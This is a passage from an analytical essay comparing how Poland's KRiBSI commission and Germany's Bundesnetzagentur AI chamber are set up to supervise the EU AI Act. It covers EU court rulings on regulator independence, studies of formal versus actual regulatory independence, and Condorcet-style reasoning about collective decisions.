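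By 2 November the commission's website had three news items, announcing its first meeting, the launch of its online services and a call for candidates for the Social Council. It also had pages for complaints and for requests for individual opinions. Enforcement had been possible for only a few days. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems becomes applicable* (2026), most of the act applied from 11 August, but the chapters on inspections, infringement cases and penalties did not. They took effect three months after publication, in the last days of October.

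Setting up the Social Council is more urgent than is usual for an advisory body, because one member of the panel that shortlists the deputies must come from it. If the commission follows that rule strictly, it cannot appoint deputies until the council exists. Without deputies, the commission has only the five members it needs for a vote, so any one of the four outsiders could prevent a decision by not attending.

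Requests for individual opinions may put the first real strain on the commission's staff. A company pays 150 zloty (about €35), describes its product or plan and gives its own view of what the law requires. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases, and is bound by its answer. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's view as the commission's opinion. The government justifies this rule as an incentive to work promptly, which it probably is. But a staff shortage can then lead to binding opinions that nobody at the commission has considered.

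The commission can later correct an opinion unless the opinion has had or may have irreversible effects. A company that relied on the opinion before the correction cannot be disadvantaged for doing so. For example, a hiring-software firm could ask whether its tool counts as a high-risk system, receive no reply for 60 days, and then sell the tool on the basis that it is not high-risk.

The ministry's staff may also write many of these opinions. Article 43 reserves only the rulings in infringement cases for the members, so the commission can authorise the unit to issue opinions in its name. Seven people from five institutions would then vote on the fines and orders, while ministry employees would decide many of the questions about which products the strict rules cover.

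KRiBSI may not stay Poland's only AI supervisor for long. According to the government's reasons for the act, it leaves the supervision of high-risk systems incomplete. The government plans further legislation to bring in the bodies already responsible for fields such as medicine, transport, public safety and border protection. Poland looks highly centralised in European comparisons partly because it has not yet legislated for the sectors where other states rely on specialised regulators.

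### Germany's chamber inside a regulator

Germany's chamber is smaller and has a narrower task. The country's AI supervision law, the KI-MIG (part of Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the supervisor for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The financial regulator BaFin, for example, supervises AI in banking and insurance.

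Section 4 creates a separate AI market surveillance chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for sensitive uses of AI by the state. It covers high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control, the courts, and elections and other democratic processes. These include software that weighs evidence in a criminal case, assesses an asylum application or helps a judge interpret the law.

The chamber consists of the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the president's vote breaks a tie, which can happen only if a member is absent or abstains. Section 4 bars direct or indirect outside influence on the chamber and forbids it to seek or accept instructions. The chamber must report to the Bundestag by 31 March each year, the same deadline KRiBSI's chair has for reporting to the Sejm.

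The chamber's seats are ex officio, so whoever holds the agency post gets the seat. The KI-MIG therefore sets no selection procedure, term of office or grounds for dismissal for the chamber. The members' security of tenure depends on their terms as heads of the Bundesnetzagentur. The law's explicit ban on instructions covers only the chamber, so the same three people have that protection when they rule on police software but not, under this law, when they rule on an ordinary employer's hiring tool.

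A group like this gains less from voting than KRiBSI might. Its members already run one organisation together, under the president's direction, and will have heard the same briefings from the same staff. The law allows them to outvote the president, but that seems unlikely to happen often. In Poland, the chair cannot give orders to a member from the financial supervisor, who may know something about credit scoring that the other members don't.

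Germany handles borrowed staff better than Poland does. The chamber has its own office and can also use the Bundesnetzagentur's people and equipment. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for it, so a minister has no legal authority to influence a case through them. This rule is also easier to apply than Poland's promise of cooperation, because the chamber's chair also heads the agency that employs the staff.

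The remaining weakness is that staff return afterwards to their ordinary work in an agency that also has a duty to promote AI. The KI-MIG lets the Bundesnetzagentur advise a public body on whether a system counts as high-risk, if the responsible ministry covers the cost under an agreement. A federal police force could get such advice, deploy the system, and later come before a chamber whose three members head the agency that gave the advice. The agency must publish the main reasons for its advice, which is some safeguard.

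### How far the chamber's powers reach

Germany's 16 federal states, the Länder, do most of the country's policing. Section 2(6) makes authorities under Land law responsible for AI that the states' public bodies supply or use, so the chamber does not supervise state police. It will mainly supervise federal bodies, such as the Federal Police and the migration office, and companies that sell them systems.

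Section 4(5) also keeps individual operations out of the chamber's remit. The chamber can examine whether a face-recognition system meets the accuracy and record-keeping requirements, but not whether the police were properly authorised to use it in a particular search.

The chamber covers only high-risk systems, and the main requirements for them do not take effect until December 2027, so it has little to enforce before then. Its first report to the Bundestag will cover 2026, before those requirements take effect.

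Once they are, two further rules will make it harder to act against a public authority. Under section 9(3), a supervisor that finds a breach by a public body must inform the authority that oversees that body and give it time to comment before acting. The supervisor can normally skip this step in urgent cases, but the law removes that exception for law enforcement. If the chamber found that the Federal Police were using a dangerously faulty system, it would have to tell the interior ministry and wait for a reply or the deadline before ordering anything.

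Section 17(2) rules out fines against public bodies. The AI Act leaves that choice to each state, and a reasonable argument for the exemption is that a fine on a federal police force moves money from one public account to another. The chamber can still order public bodies to correct or stop using a system, which may matter more, and it can still fine private suppliers. But most of the users it supervises are public bodies, so it cannot impose on them the penalty that needs no further cooperation from the offender.

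### The finance ministry clause

The weakest point in the German law is outside the chamber's remit. Section 2(7) deals with federal finance authorities, which include the customs service and the Federal Central Tax Office, when they supply or use AI to administer taxes and duties. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises this AI in its ordinary role, without the chamber's protection, and the procedure is as follows:

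1. The Bundesnetzagentur sees reason to believe that a federal finance authority is breaking the AI Act.
2. It may use its enforcement powers only with the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance.
3. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline for agreeing.
4. If the deadline passes without agreement, responsibility for the case moves from the Bundesnetzagentur to the ministry.

If the ministry disagrees with the Bundesnetzagentur or does not reply by the deadline, the ministry takes over the case. Because it oversees the authorities under suspicion, it would then be supervising part of its own administration. The deadline works against the Bundesnetzagentur, even though the ministry is the one that has to reply. The Bundesnetzagentur's best course may be to settle for whatever the ministry will accept, because a weak order is better than losing the case.

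The same procedure covers the pension institution for federal and Land public employees. Local tax offices, which assess most people's income tax, belong to the Länder and fall under Land supervisors, so the clause does not cover them. It still covers systems that could greatly affect people, such as software that selects taxpayers or shipments for checks.

A government can have good reasons to be careful here, because tax files are confidential and an outside order could disrupt revenue collection. But section 11(6) already deals with confidentiality by obliging finance authorities to hand over protected tax data when a supervisor shows that it needs them. A right to be consulted, like the one section 9(3) gives the overseers of other public bodies, would have dealt with much of the risk of disruption.

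Poland's act also has the executive check itself in one area. The prime minister, or a minister who coordinates the secret services, supervises those services' use of AI, and KRiBSI has no say. The EU's AI Act does not apply to national security, so Poland added a check where EU law required none. Germany's clause, by contrast, concerns tax administration, which is within the AI Act's scope, and it can take a case away from the supervisor that the AI Act required Germany to appoint.

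## What EU law requires of an independent supervisor

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires every national AI supervisor to exercise its powers "independently, impartially and without bias", so that its work stays objective and the regulation is applied. The article also forbids members of these authorities to do anything incompatible with their duties, and it lets each state divide the tasks to suit its own organisation. It has no rules on who appoints a supervisor, how long a term lasts or who employs the staff.

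EU data protection law goes much further, and has required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" since 1995. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the treaties, separately requires an independent authority to check that people's data are protected.

Article 74(8) brings the stricter standard into the AI Act for some high-risk systems: those for policing, migration and border control, the courts, and elections. These must go to a data protection authority or to a body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the police data directive (Directive 2016/680). Three Italian digital rights groups list the main conditions in Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes' *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025):

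- Nobody may instruct the authority or influence it from outside, directly or indirectly.
- Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints the members by a transparent procedure.
- Members may not do other work that is incompatible with the post, paid or unpaid.
- The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its member or members.
- The authority has adequate resources and a separate public budget.

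The same supervisor can therefore be lawful for hiring software and unlawful for police software. However, the stricter standard in Article 74(8) does not always apply when the state has a stake in the outcome. It does not cover software that decides who receives welfare benefits, although the user will usually be a public body.

### What the Court of Justice made of "complete independence"

The EU's highest court has set out what independence requires in a series of cases that the European Commission brought against member states. In Germany's federal states, the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data were under state oversight, so the state government could influence, cancel or replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies they supervised, and that the oversight was just the administration checking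 itself.

In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. The Court began with ordinary usage, in which a public body is independent if it can act freely, without instructions or pressure. It read the word "complete" as ruling out indirect influence as well. The Court also explained why a government is poorly placed to be a neutral overseer. The government may be a partner in the project under investigation, want a company's database for tax or police work, or favour a firm that matters to the local economy.

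The Commission did not have to show that any government had actually interfered. The Court held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough, because an authority might shape its decisions in advance to suit its overseer. The Court called this "prior compliance". It also said that an authority guarding a fundamental right must be above suspicion of partiality.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had wanted the Commission to prove that the oversight did harm. SCL's *The Independence Illusion*, a critical comment on the case, took the same side, arguing that someone must be able to step in when a regulator misbehaves. Germany made a similar appeal to democracy, and the Court answered that a parliament can still appoint the heads of an authority, define its powers and demand reports, and that courts can review its decisions. This answer deals well with an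 authority that breaks the law, but less well with one that opens hardly any cases, because courts then have few decisions to review.

Austria's data protection commission, the DSK, was tied to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, although it looked independent on paper. Its six members served five-year terms and could hold other jobs, and nobody could instruct them. But the member who ran its daily business had always been a Chancellery official, its office staff were all Chancellery officials, and the Chancellor could demand information about any part of its work at any time.

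Austria replied that the staff followed only the DSK's instructions in their work and merely carried out its decisions. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union called freedom from instructions essential but not sufficient. An official whose superior decides on promotions has a reason to anticipate that superior's wishes. Members with other jobs and a heavy workload rely on their staff, and here the staff belonged to a department that the DSK was supposed to supervise. The Court ruled against all three ties. It accepted that an authority's budget may fall under a ministry, but the 2016 directive is stricter on this point.

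*Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned a supervisor's term of office. Hungary's data protection supervisor, Mr Jóri, began a six-year term in September 2008. A new constitution replaced his office with a new authority and ended his term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. Hungary argued that it had only changed the institution and had never interfered with the supervisor's freedom in daily work. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that states may redesign their supervisors but held that they must let the incumbent serve out the term. Otherwise, every supervisor would work under the threat of removal by reorganisation. By the time of the judgment, Jóri's original term had less than six months left.

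The fourth case, C-718/18, concerned the Bundesnetzagentur as energy regulator. EU electricity and gas directives reserve certain decisions for national energy regulators, including how to calculate network charges. German law let the government set much of the method in great detail by ordinance. According to the law firm White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, the Court ruled in September 2021 that this breached the directives, and that parliament could not restrict the regulator's reserved powers by statute either.

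Germany again objected that this was undemocratic. The Court answered that EU legislation already supplied detailed criteria and that affected companies can challenge a regulator's decisions before an independent body. FRA's *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021) quotes the latter requirement from the ruling. White & Case finds this highly problematic. German courts review the agency's regulatory choices only lightly, so fewer limits from parliament would leave companies with less protection.

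The energy case shows that EU law can require strict independence outside data protection. But the requirement depends heavily on the legislation. The Court was protecting powers that the directives had expressly reserved for the regulator, and Article 70 contains no comparable list of decisions that a national parliament must leave to the supervisor.

### Members with government posts

In June 2021 the Commission opened an infringement case against Belgium over members of its data protection authority who also worked for the government. According to CEDPO's *Privacy News 11/06/2021* (2021), the Commission objected that some members reported to a management committee that depended on the government, took part in government projects on COVID-19 contact tracing, or belonged to the state's Information Security Committee.

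The Brussels Times' *Commission to start legal action against Belgium for GDPR infringements* named one of them, Frank Robben, who ran the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which had helped set up the Belgian tracing system. Robben was also the main drafter of the Information Security Committee's decisions. He could therefore have judged arrangements he had helped to design.

According to De Bandt's *Belgium faces further action by EU Commission*, the Commission sent Belgium a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before court, on 12 November 2021. By April 2022 the case had been resolved, according to a letter from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The letter described the case as one about two external members (EDPB (2022)). The Court never ruled on the case, so it is evidence only of the Commission's view.

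That view does not rule out every ex officio seat. The Commission was worried about ties to the administration the authority had to supervise, and a member from an independent regulator may have none. The four outside members of Poland's KRiBSI would cause this problem mainly if a regulator's own AI came before them. Their lack of a fixed term looks more serious, given what the Court said about Hungary. Germany's chamber is closer to the Belgian situation, because its members' agency may advise public bodies.

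A fixed term protects a member only if a court can enforce it. Belgium faced a further case over dismissals. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the Commission objected because members dismissed in July 2022 had no effective way to challenge their dismissal in court.

### Would ministry staff sink an AI commission?

Poland's commission shares the DSK's central weakness, because its staff are employed by a ministry that it may have to investigate. Declaring them independent does not fix this, since Austrian law had also specified whose instructions the DSK's staff were to follow. The Polish chair and deputies work full-time, so the commission relies on its staff somewhat less than the DSK did. But the Court treated that reliance as only an aggravating fact, and held that the overlap between the DSK's office and the Chancellery was "in any event" incompatible with complete independence.

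For the systems in Article 74(8), the directive itself requires an authority to choose its own staff and direct them exclusively, so the comparison with Austria is unnecessary. A commission staffed by ministry employees does not meet this requirement. If KRiBSI is still the supervisor for police and border software when the high-risk requirements take effect, Poland will have to change the commission's staffing. The planned move of supervision in those fields to other bodies could solve the problem if those bodies meet the same conditions.

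Outside those fields the argument is much weaker. Article 70 does not contain the word "complete", on which the Court relied when it extended independence to cover indirect influence. No article of the Charter requires an independent AI supervisor. I think the structure of the Act matters most on any reading, because if Article 70 already required everything in the police directive, Article 74(8) would add almost nothing.

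Some of the case law should still apply. The Court derived freedom from instructions and pressure from the ordinary meaning of "independence", before it considered the word "complete". A minister who told officials to drop a case against a particular company would therefore breach Article 70 as well. The Court's concern about partiality also has a basis in Article 70, which expressly requires impartiality. Having ministry staff check a hiring firm is probably compatible with that requirement, but having them investigate a project that their own ministry funds is much harder to defend. Hungary's choice of a minister is harder still to defend, because the person who must be free of the government's instructions is a member of the government.

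The German finance ministry clause could fail on the same ground. In 2010 the Court condemned the power to cancel and replace a supervisor's decisions, and taking a case away from the supervisor comes close to that power.

Governments can reasonably reply that ministries have supervised products for decades. The AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines a market surveillance authority by reference to the 2019 regulation on product checks. Article 11 of that regulation already requires authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". If those words excluded ministry units, France's consumer directorate would have been inspecting products unlawfully for years. The lawmakers who reused this wording presumably knew that ministry units already worked under it.

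The reply has two limits. First, long practice was not enough to protect Germany's data protection system, which was almost 30 years old when the Court rejected it, although the legal text in that case was stricter. Second, a state has little at stake when an inspector recalls a toy, but much more when the inspector examines its own welfare software or a tool from a national AI champion. Those are the interests the Court listed in 2010. Garante Privacy (2024), Italy's data protection authority and an obvious candidate for the supervisory role, argued along similar lines that Article 70's independence follows from the "constitutional" dimension of the AI rules. The argument is strong for AI used by public bodies, but it would be a bold reading of Article 70 for ordinary commercial products.

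### What the Commission has told governments

The Commission raised independence with Italy in November 2024, in a detailed opinion on the country's draft AI law, which already gave supervision to the two government agencies that Italy has since appointed. According to the paper by Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, the Commission reminded Italy that national AI authorities need the level of independence in the police directive, with its full list of conditions. The groups concluded that government agencies cannot qualify, even though the directive allows a government to appoint an authority's members. *AI Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports more briefly that the Commission stressed the authorities' independence.

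It is unclear how much weight that passage carried. The opinion was issued under a procedure for checking national technical rules before adoption, and Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, notes that it formally concerned two other parts of the draft, on public purchasing and on labelling AI content. But Agrati (2025) recounts that the opinion warned that ignoring its points could lead to infringement proceedings. Italy nevertheless kept both agencies in the final law.

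The Commission's later guidance fits the narrower reading, in which only the sensitive fields need the full conditions. In a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the head of the European Commission's digital department asked each state to show that its Article 74(8) authority met Articles 41 to 44 of the police directive. He did not ask this about other market surveillance authorities. He also asked how states prevented conflicts of interest in the bodies that approve testing laboratories.

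A government whose supervisor falls short of these requirements may have years before a judgment forces a change. The Commission sent its first letter about the DSK in July 2005, and the Court ruled in October 2012. A company might obtain a judgment sooner by contesting a fine in a national court on the ground that the supervisor lacked independence, since that court could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

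## Whether legal independence changes what regulators do

In its data protection cases, the Court of Justice treated the mere risk of political influence as enough to compromise independence, so it did not have to examine how often governments use the ties that the law leaves them. Political scientists have studied this by comparing formal independence, a regulator's legal protection from outside instruction, with actual independence, how far it decides without outside influence in practice. Their evidence comes almost entirely from authorities that regulate markets and products. On average, it shows a modest link between formal and actual independence, with many exceptions.

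### Scoring a statute

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). They worked in seven fields: telecoms, electricity, financial markets, competition, medicines, food safety and the environment. Officials filled in a questionnaire about what their statutes provided, and Gilardi sorted the answers into five dimensions, each worth a fifth of the total:

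- **The head:** length of term, who appoints and can dismiss, other government posts, renewal, and whether the law requires an independent person.
- **The board:** the same questions about its members.
- **Government and parliament:** whether the law states that the regulator is independent, what it must report, and who other than a court can overturn its decisions.
- **Money and organisation:** where the budget comes from and who controls it, who sets the internal structure, and who hires and fires.
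- **Powers:** whether the regulator decides alone, shares the task with others, or only advises.

Each answer has a fixed value. For example, a five-year term for the head scores 0.60, and a term of more than eight years scores 1. Gilardi recorded 0 for the whole index where a ministry regulated directly, as in about a fifth of cases. The highest index score was 0.83.

Some of these values are hard to defend. Gilardi rates appointment by parliament as more independent than appointment by the cabinet, although a cabinet usually commands a parliamentary majority. Hanretty and Koop raised this objection and several others in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. They argued that a regulator with wide powers isn't necessarily independent, and that a law that doesn't mention dismissal may protect an agency's head better than a law with weak rules on it.

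Hanretty and Koop instead estimate the weights from data. They collected answers from 175 regulators worldwide and analysed them with a method from educational testing that can show which exam questions separate strong candidates from weak ones. Here the regulators are the candidates and the legal provisions are the questions. A provision gets a heavy weight if regulators that have it also tend to have the other protections, and almost none if it is unrelated to the rest. They dropped the four of Gilardi's items that failed this test: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the regulator must report to parliament, and whether it is the only regulator in its field. The length of board members' terms was the most informative item.

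### A minister, a commission and an agency

The table applies eight of Gilardi's items to three designs: Hungary's minister; Poland's commission, KRiBSI, with its chair as the head; and a hypothetical agency with its own budget and staff. The cabinet appoints the agency's director for a six-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss the director only for reasons unrelated to policy. State funding and industry fees pay for the agency, and the national audit office checks its accounts.

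| Item | Hungary's minister | KRiBSI | Invented agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the head's term | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Who appoints the head | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Grounds for dismissal | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Other government posts | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renewal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average for the head** | **0** | **0.65** | **0.64** |
| Source of the budget | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Control of the budget | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
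| Control of staff | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Average for money and staff** | **0** | **0.28** | **0.72** |

The minister's zeros follow from Gilardi's rule about ministries. KRiBSI's chair is as well protected as the agency's director, so those two designs differ only on money and staff. Even the commission's 0.28 is lenient, because it includes credit for the chair's part in deciding which costs to cut and for the director general's duty to cooperate with the chair on personnel. A stricter coder would assign both powers to the ministry and enter 0 for each.

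KRiBSI's chair scores high, but the other six members score lower. The two deputies still score fairly high. They have five-year terms (0.60), and Gilardi gives full marks when the head of a body appoints its members, since no politician is involved. The four members from other regulators, who together hold a majority of the votes, score low. They have no fixed term (0), they hold posts elsewhere in the public administration (0), and the act has no rules on recalling them (0.33).

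The statistical index would hide most of the commission's weakness. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2012) gives a weight of 1.52 to whether the agency's head may hold other government posts, but only 0.13 each to control of staff and the source of the budget, and 0.16 to control of the budget. On the items in the table, KRiBSI and the invented agency therefore score almost the same.

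A low weight means only that control of staff varies separately from the other protections. Staff may still strongly influence a regulator's decisions, and the Court of Justice condemned Austria's staffing arrangements. But the low weight does affect how far the studies below apply to Poland, because they mostly measure how well the law protects heads and boards.

### From the statute to practice

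Actual independence is harder to score than legal independence because informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister, goes unrecorded. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, made an early attempt to assess it and compare it with the independence set out in statute. His indicators included how often regulators and politicians are in contact, whether politicians influence the regulator's budget and internal organisation, and whether appointments follow party lines.

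Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compare the formal and actual independence of 16 regulators of finance, telecoms and competition. A regulator that scored one point higher on formal independence scored on average 0.37 points higher on actual independence, and formal independence accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

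The individual cases support that conclusion better than the average does. With only 16 regulators, the standard error is 0.43, so the data are consistent with both no link and a one-for-one link. Maggetti's findings on other factors may be more useful. Older agencies tended to be freer from politicians, as did agencies with strong formal protection in countries with many veto players, meaning parties or chambers that must agree before policy can change.

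Hanretty and Koop tested the link on a larger scale. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They then combined two signs of political dependence, how often an agency changed its head and how often a head left within six months of a change of government, into one measure of actual independence.

Formal independence made a small difference. An increase of one standard deviation, a sizeable improvement in a statute, was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation on the study's scale. The rule of law, measured with World Bank data, had by far the largest effect. According to the study's calculations, Greece would need the third-strongest statute in the sample and a rule of law like Norway's to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's.

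Countries that write strong protections for regulators into law also differ from others in many ways, so a raw correlation between formal and actual independence may not show what the protections themselves do. In Hanretty and Koop's study, these differences seem to have hidden an effect. The raw correlation was 0.03, practically zero, and a link appeared only once they allowed for the rule of law and the number of veto players. Veto players may explain at least part of this. Gilardi found that countries with many veto players give their regulators weaker formal protection, while Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in such countries are freer in practice, so the two tendencies work in opposite directions in the raw figures.

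The result therefore depends on whether Hanretty and Koop chose and measured the right controls. It also depends somewhat on the six-month window. When they counted departures within nine or twelve months instead, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant.

Long tenure is ambiguous evidence too, because a head who pleases every minister also stays in office. Hanretty and Koop looked for such people among the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen had worked at agencies where no head had left soon after a change of government, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest subservience. This makes deference seem less likely among the longest-serving heads, but it cannot rule it out among those who served six or eight years.

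### Who gets the protected posts

A government that cannot instruct a regulator can still choose who runs it. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied about 700 appointments of heads, deputy heads and board members at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. Appointees counted as having party ties if they had held public or party office, stood for election, worked as an aide to a party politician or been a party member, or if the press described them as close to a party.

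In the fifth of appointments with the weakest legal protection, 14 per cent of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent in the fifth with the strongest protection. The middle groups were all around 20 per cent, so most of the difference comes from the best-protected posts. After adjusting for the agency's size and age, the rule of law and other factors, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated that the probability of a party-linked appointment rose from 3 per cent at the bottom of the independence scale to more than 25 per cent at the top. The odds were almost three times as high for an agency's top post as for other posts.

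The proposed explanation is that politicians who give up formal control look for an informal substitute. Ennser-Jedenastik also considers whether the causation could run the other way, since a country with a habit of party appointments may need stronger laws to convince investors that its regulators are neutral. National habits do vary widely, and none of the appointees in Denmark or Finland had ties to the government. But the pattern also holds among agencies in the same country, which a national habit cannot easily explain. Another possible explanation is that governments give the strongest protection to the agencies they care about most and also take the most care over who runs them.

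Ennser-Jedenastik's finding is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's, although they seem to point in opposite directions. Suppose a government appoints an ally for six years and the law prevents the next government from dismissing her. Hanretty and Koop's measure would count her as independent because she stays through a change of government, while Ennser-Jedenastik would count her as a political appointee. Both would be right, because the legal protection does little while her allies are in power but matters a great deal after they lose office. Ennser-Jedenastik's earlier work fits this account, since it found that strong legal protection helped agency heads with ties to opposition parties keep their posts.

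Some governments would welcome that result. Gilardi argues that politicians create independent regulators partly because they expect to lose office and want to bind their successors.

The first chair of Poland's KRiBSI came from the civil service, which does not count as a party tie under Ennser-Jedenastik's criteria. But the post is powerful and well protected, so any parliamentary majority has good reason to want an ally in it.

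Formal protection can also erode after a government grants it. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, report that national politicians in Europe politicised their regulators of markets such as communications and energy after giving them significant powers. An independence score based on the original statute would not reflect this.

### Whether protected regulators do better work

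Independence is mainly useful if it leads to better decisions, and few researchers have tested directly whether it does. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, did so for competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, in 30 mostly rich countries from 2005 to 2014. They measured quality by the one-to-five star rating that the trade publication Global Competition Review gives each authority every year. The ratings combine the editors' judgement with a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

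A competition authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of being rated four stars or more. Moving it into the top fifth for formal independence, with everything else unchanged, raised that chance to just over 40 per cent. Adding 100 staff had a smaller effect, even though half the observations were of authorities with fewer than 100 people working on competition.

A similar increase in duties to report to politicians lowered the chance of four stars to about 12 per cent, though this result was not significant in every version of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty suspect that routine plans and reports take up time, or that regulators start to anticipate what politicians will say about them. They still see a democratic case for such duties. KRiBSI's chair and Germany's AI chamber must both report to parliament every year.

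Individual authorities often depart from the average. Germany's cartel office had one of the lower scores for formal independence and rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority had the highest score after 2013 and stayed at three stars. Poland's competition office, which now names one of KRiBSI's members, had the lowest score and received between two and a half and three stars.

Koop and Hanretty handle the differences between countries in three ways. They control for the general effectiveness of each country's government, so that a competition authority doesn't get credit for a good civil service. They allow each country its own baseline. And when a reform changes an authority's statute, they treat the authority as a new body, so they can compare the same country before and after. Greece strengthened its authority's independence in 2012, and the authority's rating rose from two and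 a half stars to three and then three and a half. But the reform came during a bailout that changed much else in Greece's public administration. A government that strengthens a statute may also be taking competition policy more seriously in other ways, so the statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of the government's intentions.

The estimated effect of formal independence also depends on how performance is measured. National competition agencies in Europe show no significant gain from formal independence when they are judged by foreign investment and consumer prices instead of expert ratings. Koop and Hanretty avoided such outcomes because they depend on much besides the regulator. Expert ratings may instead miss the effect on consumers, because lawyers may admire a careful procedure that achieves little for them.

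Gilardi and Maggetti also cite Britain's Financial Services Authority as a warning. It was independent in law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but it still drew public blame for supervising lightly and failing to prevent the financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

### How far this reaches AI supervisors

None of these studies covers AI supervisors, and it would be too early to repeat them. Turnover is informative only after an agency has had several heads and the government has changed several times. Expert ratings need lawyers and companies who have been through cases, and KRiBSI has only just gained the power to bring them. The seven fields that Gilardi scored and later researchers reused did not include data protection, whose authorities are the closest legal counterparts to AI supervisors.

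Telecoms regulators are a closer comparison, since the studies' samples include them and many member states are giving them the job of supervising AI. But the evidence on them is about setting rules for network companies. An AI supervisor will more often have to inspect products, sometimes its own government's.

Koop and Hanretty's study of quality also excluded the design that matters most here, authorities inside a ministry, such as the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. They had ratings for only a few and did not think it right to give them a zero on the independence scale. They therefore found that separate agencies with more protection tend to have better ratings, but did not test whether separate agencies outperform ministry units. Preferring KRiBSI to Hungary's minister on grounds of quality is an extrapolation from that finding, though a reasonable one.

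*Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies*, by Maman, Jordana and colleagues, offers a tool for comparing regulators on more than independence. It covers transparency, accountability, participation and inclusiveness, both in law and in practice. It could be useful for studying AI supervisors sooner than the turnover measures, because researchers don't have to wait for a change of government to check whether a new body publishes its decisions.

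Germany may eventually provide a better test of legal independence than any comparison between countries, because its ban on instructions protects the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur only when they sit as the AI chamber. If ministers pressure the agency, the effect should appear first in its ordinary AI cases. The comparison would still be imperfect, because ministers probably care more about police software, which the chamber handles, than about hiring tools, which fall under the agency's ordinary work.

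## Deciding as a group or under one head

Research on legal independence does not settle how many people should make a supervisor's decisions. The main argument for a group is that several people make fewer mistakes than one. This is true under some conditions, which a commission that relies on borrowed staff can easily fail to meet.

### When a vote improves a decision

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority vote is right on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that every voter is equally likely to be right and that voters make mistakes independently of one another.

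Suppose five commissioners must decide whether a hiring tool breaks the rules, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are. There are ways to choose which three are right (ten) and which four (five), so if *p* is each member's chance of being right, the majority's chance is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* at 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. The commission is right in 68 per cent of cases, although each member is right in only 60 per cent, because members who are right often outvote a colleague who is wrong.

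By the same formula, a group whose members are more often wrong than right does worse than a single member. If each member is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 41 per cent of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

| Chance of a correct decision | One member | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
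| Each right 45% of the time, independently | 45% | 43% | 41% | 39% |
| Each right 60% of the time, all using one staff brief | 60% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The last row assumes that the staff brief points to the right answer in five cases out of eight, and that each member reads it correctly nine times in ten. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the vote now corrects only misreadings of the brief. When the brief is wrong, nearly all the members are wrong together. If members just adopt its recommendation, the vote is no more accurate than the brief.

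*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading, and more jurors cannot raise it beyond that limit. Secret ballots don't remove the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods.

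For an AI supervisor, where members get their information therefore matters at least as much as how many members there are. The four outside members of Poland's commission could bring evidence from their own regulators, but they lose much of that advantage if they have read only the ministry unit's file. A second technical assessment, written by different people, could improve accuracy more than adding two members.

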